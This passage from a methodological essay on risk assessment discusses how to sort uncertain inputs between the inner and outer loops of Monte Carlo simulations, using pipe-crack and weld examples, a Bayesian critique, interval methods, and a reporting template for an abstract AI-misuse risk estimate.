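They then ran two loops with 100 draws in each. The percentile curves were far apart when they put the starting time in the outer loop, but almost coincided when they put the growth rate there instead. The table applies their distributions to the chance of a leak by month 400.

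| Input in the outer loop | 5th percentile | Mean | 95th percentile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time until the crack starts | 0% | 42% | 100% |
| Crack growth rate | 41% | 42% | 42% |
| Shape parameter of the starting time | 37% | 42% | 47% |

In the first row, the time the crack starts is known in each world. The pipe leaks about eight months later, so by month 400 a leak is either nearly certain or nearly impossible. In the second row, the growth rate changes the time to leak by only a few months. The mean is the same in both rows because the order of averaging over the two inputs doesn't affect it. Jyrkama and Pandey call the outer percentiles "sensitivity bounds" because they show how much the answer depends on the chosen input, not how confident anyone should be in the 42%.

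They do accept two loops for the case in the last row, where engineers are unsure of the distribution itself. In their version, the shape parameter has a mean of 3 and a standard deviation of 0.5. More simulation then narrows the bounds at first but eventually stops narrowing them.

Their warning applies to any analyst who assigns inputs to loops for convenience. The program treats the shape parameter as one more random input, so the mathematics alone doesn't make the last row more meaningful than the first. However, all pipes of the same type share a shape parameter, while each has its own starting time. With 100 such pipes, drawing one starting time in the outer loop and using it for every pipe would make nearly all of them leak by month 400 or nearly none. In reality, if the shape parameter is 3, about 42 would leak, give or take 5. Der Kiureghian and Ditlevsen consider this kind of dependence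 between events more important than knowing which uncertainties further research could reduce.

In a misuse model, the attackers all use the same AI model, and this determines which inputs belong in the outer loop. The objection is stronger for loss of control, because it can happen only once. In that case, the bounds show only how far the estimate would move if someone learned the values of the outer-loop inputs, so the analyst has to say which inputs those are.

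### Re-sorting the inputs of a weld model

The PNNL study mentioned earlier, *Robustness of RISMC Insights under Alternative Aleatory/Epistemic Uncertainty Classifications* (Unwin, Eslinger and Johnson, 2012), tested how much the sorting matters in a realistic model of a weld in a pipe connected to a reactor's pressuriser. Cracks can start in the weld and grow through the pipe wall, and the model calculated the pressure at which the weld would burst after 60 years.

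They ran the model under eight ways of sorting the inputs between the inner and outer loops. One put every main input in the inner loop, and another put nearly all of them in the outer loop. Five moved only selected inputs, such as the stress left in the metal by welding. The last one split two inputs, drawing the parameters of their distributions in the outer loop and individual values in the inner loop. Each case used 3,000 worlds with 3,000 inner draws per world, which produced nine million burst pressures.

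| Output | What happened when the sorting changed |
|---|---|
| All nine million pressures pooled together | Almost nothing changed |
| The range of mean pressures across worlds | It changed substantially, mainly with the placing of the welding stress |
| The range of a low percentile across worlds | It changed, though less at the 25th percentile than for the means |
| Scatter plots of ten worlds | The balance between scatter within worlds and between them changed visibly |

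The pooled results had to agree, apart from small differences in the split case, because pooling ignores which loop a draw came from. In the other seven cases, the share of runs in which a crack started within 60 years stayed between 96.17% and 96.26%. But a cautious estimate of the mean burst pressure, which the true mean had a 95% chance of exceeding, differed between cases by more than 30 megapascals, about twice the pipe's normal operating pressure. The 5th percentile was hard to compare because about 17% of the runs had a crack right through the wall and a burst pressure of zero.

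Unwin and colleagues conclude that if the two kinds of uncertainty really differ, analysts need a more consistent and defensible basis for sorting them. Their study shows that the choice matters, but not that every sorting is equally good. They moved inputs between loops without deciding whether the question was about one weld or many, and that decision would have ruled out some of the eight cases. For AI models, analysts can sort an input by asking whether knowing its value for one event would reveal its value for the next. Some inputs will remain doubtful, and for those the report should show the result under both sortings.

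### Why not use one overall probability?

Some Bayesians, who treat every probability as a degree of belief, doubt that analysts need to sort uncertainties. Winkler (1996), in *Uncertainty in probabilistic risk assessment*, holds that at a basic level "uncertainty is uncertainty" and that dividing it into types is questionable. Winkler accepts that the division draws attention to real problems, such as how to structure a model and what information to gather, but would rather address them directly. *Rethinking Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty (2024)* makes a similar argument about machine learning and proposes deriving measures of uncertainty from the decision at hand.

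Howard's analysis makes the objection precise. It concerns a number that you would adopt as the probability of an event if you knew it, such as the true bias of a coin. If you don't know the number, the probability you should assign to a single event is the mean of your distribution for it, and you should also use that mean for any choice you must make without learning more. In the example with 100 attacks, the mean is 5%, so that is the probability that a particular attack succeeds. The median of the analyst's distribution is only 3.6%, and Howard specifically rejects using the median.

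This is right for one event, but the same analysis shows why it doesn't excuse redrawing. For several events, Howard finds that the probability depends on more than the mean. The chance that two attacks both succeed is the average of p², the chance that three do is the average of p³, and so on. In the example:

| Outcome | Success chance redrawn | Success chance drawn once |
|---|---|---|
| One attack succeeds | 5% | 5% |
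| Two attacks both succeed | 0.25% | 0.48% |
| Three attacks all succeed | 0.013% | 0.065% |
| The next attack succeeds, after one success | 5% | 9.5% |

The last row reflects learning, as with the unknown catastrophe rate earlier. Howard's example is a group of nuclear plants with a low failure probability, where one failure can greatly increase the probability assigned to a second.

So even a Bayesian who wants only the overall probability of a bad year needs the program to draw each fixed unknown once per world. The objection does show that many choices can be made without a second loop.

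### Intervals instead of probabilities

Other critics, including Chowdhary and Dupuis, object to putting probabilities on ignorance. In *Confidence in Probabilistic Risk Assessment*, Zanetti (2023) argues against precise probabilities for scientific uncertainty and proposes that scientists state their confidence in sets of probabilities.

The simplest alternative is an interval. The analyst says only that the success chance lies between 0.3% and 14.6%, then calculates the result at the values that make it lowest and highest. The probability of 10 or more successes in a year then ranges from nearly 0 to 93%, compared with 16% from the probability distribution.

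Li and colleagues found the same loss of precision for a structure that fails if the load exceeds its strength. With known averages and spreads for the load and the strength, the chance of failure was 0.27%. When they allowed each average to vary by 10% and the spreads by 10% to 25%, the chance ranged from about 0.005% to 2.8%, a range they judged too wide to be meaningful.

A *possibility distribution* gives more detail through a set of nested intervals, each with a degree of confidence that it contains the true value. An expert might be certain that the success chance is between 0.3% and 14.6%, be 50% confident that it is between 2% and 8%, and have a best guess of 5%. Chojnacki, Baccou and Destercke (2007), in *Numerical sensitivity and efficiency in the treatment of epistemic and aleatory uncertainty*, describe how to combine such intervals with random draws. For the misuse example, the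 calculation would be:

```
repeat 100 times:                            # one year's luck
    luck = 100 random numbers from 0 to 1    # one per attack
    for each of 21 confidence levels:
        low, high = interval for success_chance at this level
        fewest = how many numbers in luck are below low
        most   = how many numbers in luck are below high
        save level, fewest, most
```

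Each confidence level has two exceedance curves, one for the low end of its interval and one for the high end. The true curve lies between them if the interval contains the true value. This example needs 2,100 interval calculations, and in a complicated model each one may require a search for the lowest and highest results. Chojnacki and colleagues cut the number to 200 by calculating only the widest and narrowest intervals. If the decision maker wants an average over the levels, picking one level at random for each draw cuts the number to 100.

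Interval methods still need each unknown to have one value throughout the model, but breaking this rule can make the range of results too wide rather than too narrow. Suppose between 20% and 80% of attackers use one route and the rest use another, and either route would bring 10 successes a year if everyone used it. The total is 10 whatever the split, but a program that treats the two shares as separate intervals gives a total between 4 and 16.

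The main drawback of intervals is that they often can't settle a decision. The defence costs $9 million and would save between $1.6 million and $14.4 million, so the company needs a further rule, such as preparing for the worst case. As a compromise, Chowdhary and Dupuis start from a best-guess distribution and calculate bounds that hold for every distribution within a set distance of it, measured by relative entropy. If the best guess is even odds and the maximum distance is 0.1, the credence in the $18 million world can range from 28% to 72%. The average loss is then between $6.5 million and $13.5 million, instead of between $2 million and $18 million. Somebody has to choose the maximum distance, and for regulation Chowdhary and Dupuis suggest that the interested parties negotiate it before any testing.

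Li and colleagues recommend intervals when data are scarce and only the worst case matters. They point out that intervals and their fuzzy version, which resembles a possibility distribution, lack the built-in way of incorporating new data that probabilities have. When they updated a Bayesian version of their example with five measurements each of strength and load, the 90% range for the failure chance moved from between nearly zero and 11% to between 0.7% and 20%. The range widened in percentage points because the measured loads were heavier than expected, so useful evidence doesn't always narrow an estimate. For critical decisions where the best method is unclear, they advise trying several and checking whether all lead to the same choice.

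### A reporting template

A reader needs a few facts to tell whether a published interval describes luck, ignorance or both. One of them is the share of the variance that comes from fixed unknowns. An analyst can estimate it without a full second loop by simulating just two years in each world:

```
repeat 10,000 times:                        # one world
    success_chance = draw_beta(1, 19)
    save simulate_year(success_chance) in first
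    save simulate_year(success_chance) in second

share = correlation between first and second
```

The two years have separate luck, so they are correlated only because they share fixed unknowns. The correlation equals the variance between worlds divided by the total variance, which is 83% in this example.

The template below shows how an analyst could report the example. The alternative sorting assumes that half the attackers use one AI model and half use another, and that the two models' abilities are unrelated.

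| Item to report | Entry for the misuse example |
|---|---|
| Inputs, and the level at which the program draws each | Success chance: once per world. Success or failure: once per attack. Number of attacks: fixed at 100 a year. |
| Reason for any shared draw | All attackers use the same version of one AI model. |
| What the interval describes | The 90% range for *expected* annual successes is 0.3 to 14.6. The 90% range for successes in a single year, including luck, is 0 to 16. |
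| Main result | The chance of 20 or more successes next year is 2.2%. |
| Result under an alternative sorting | With two unrelated AI models, the chance is 0.5%. |
| Share of variance due to fixed unknowns | 83%, or 71% under the alternative sorting. |
| Evidence that could change the result | Tests of this version on the attack step, and separate evidence on how it performs against defended networks. |
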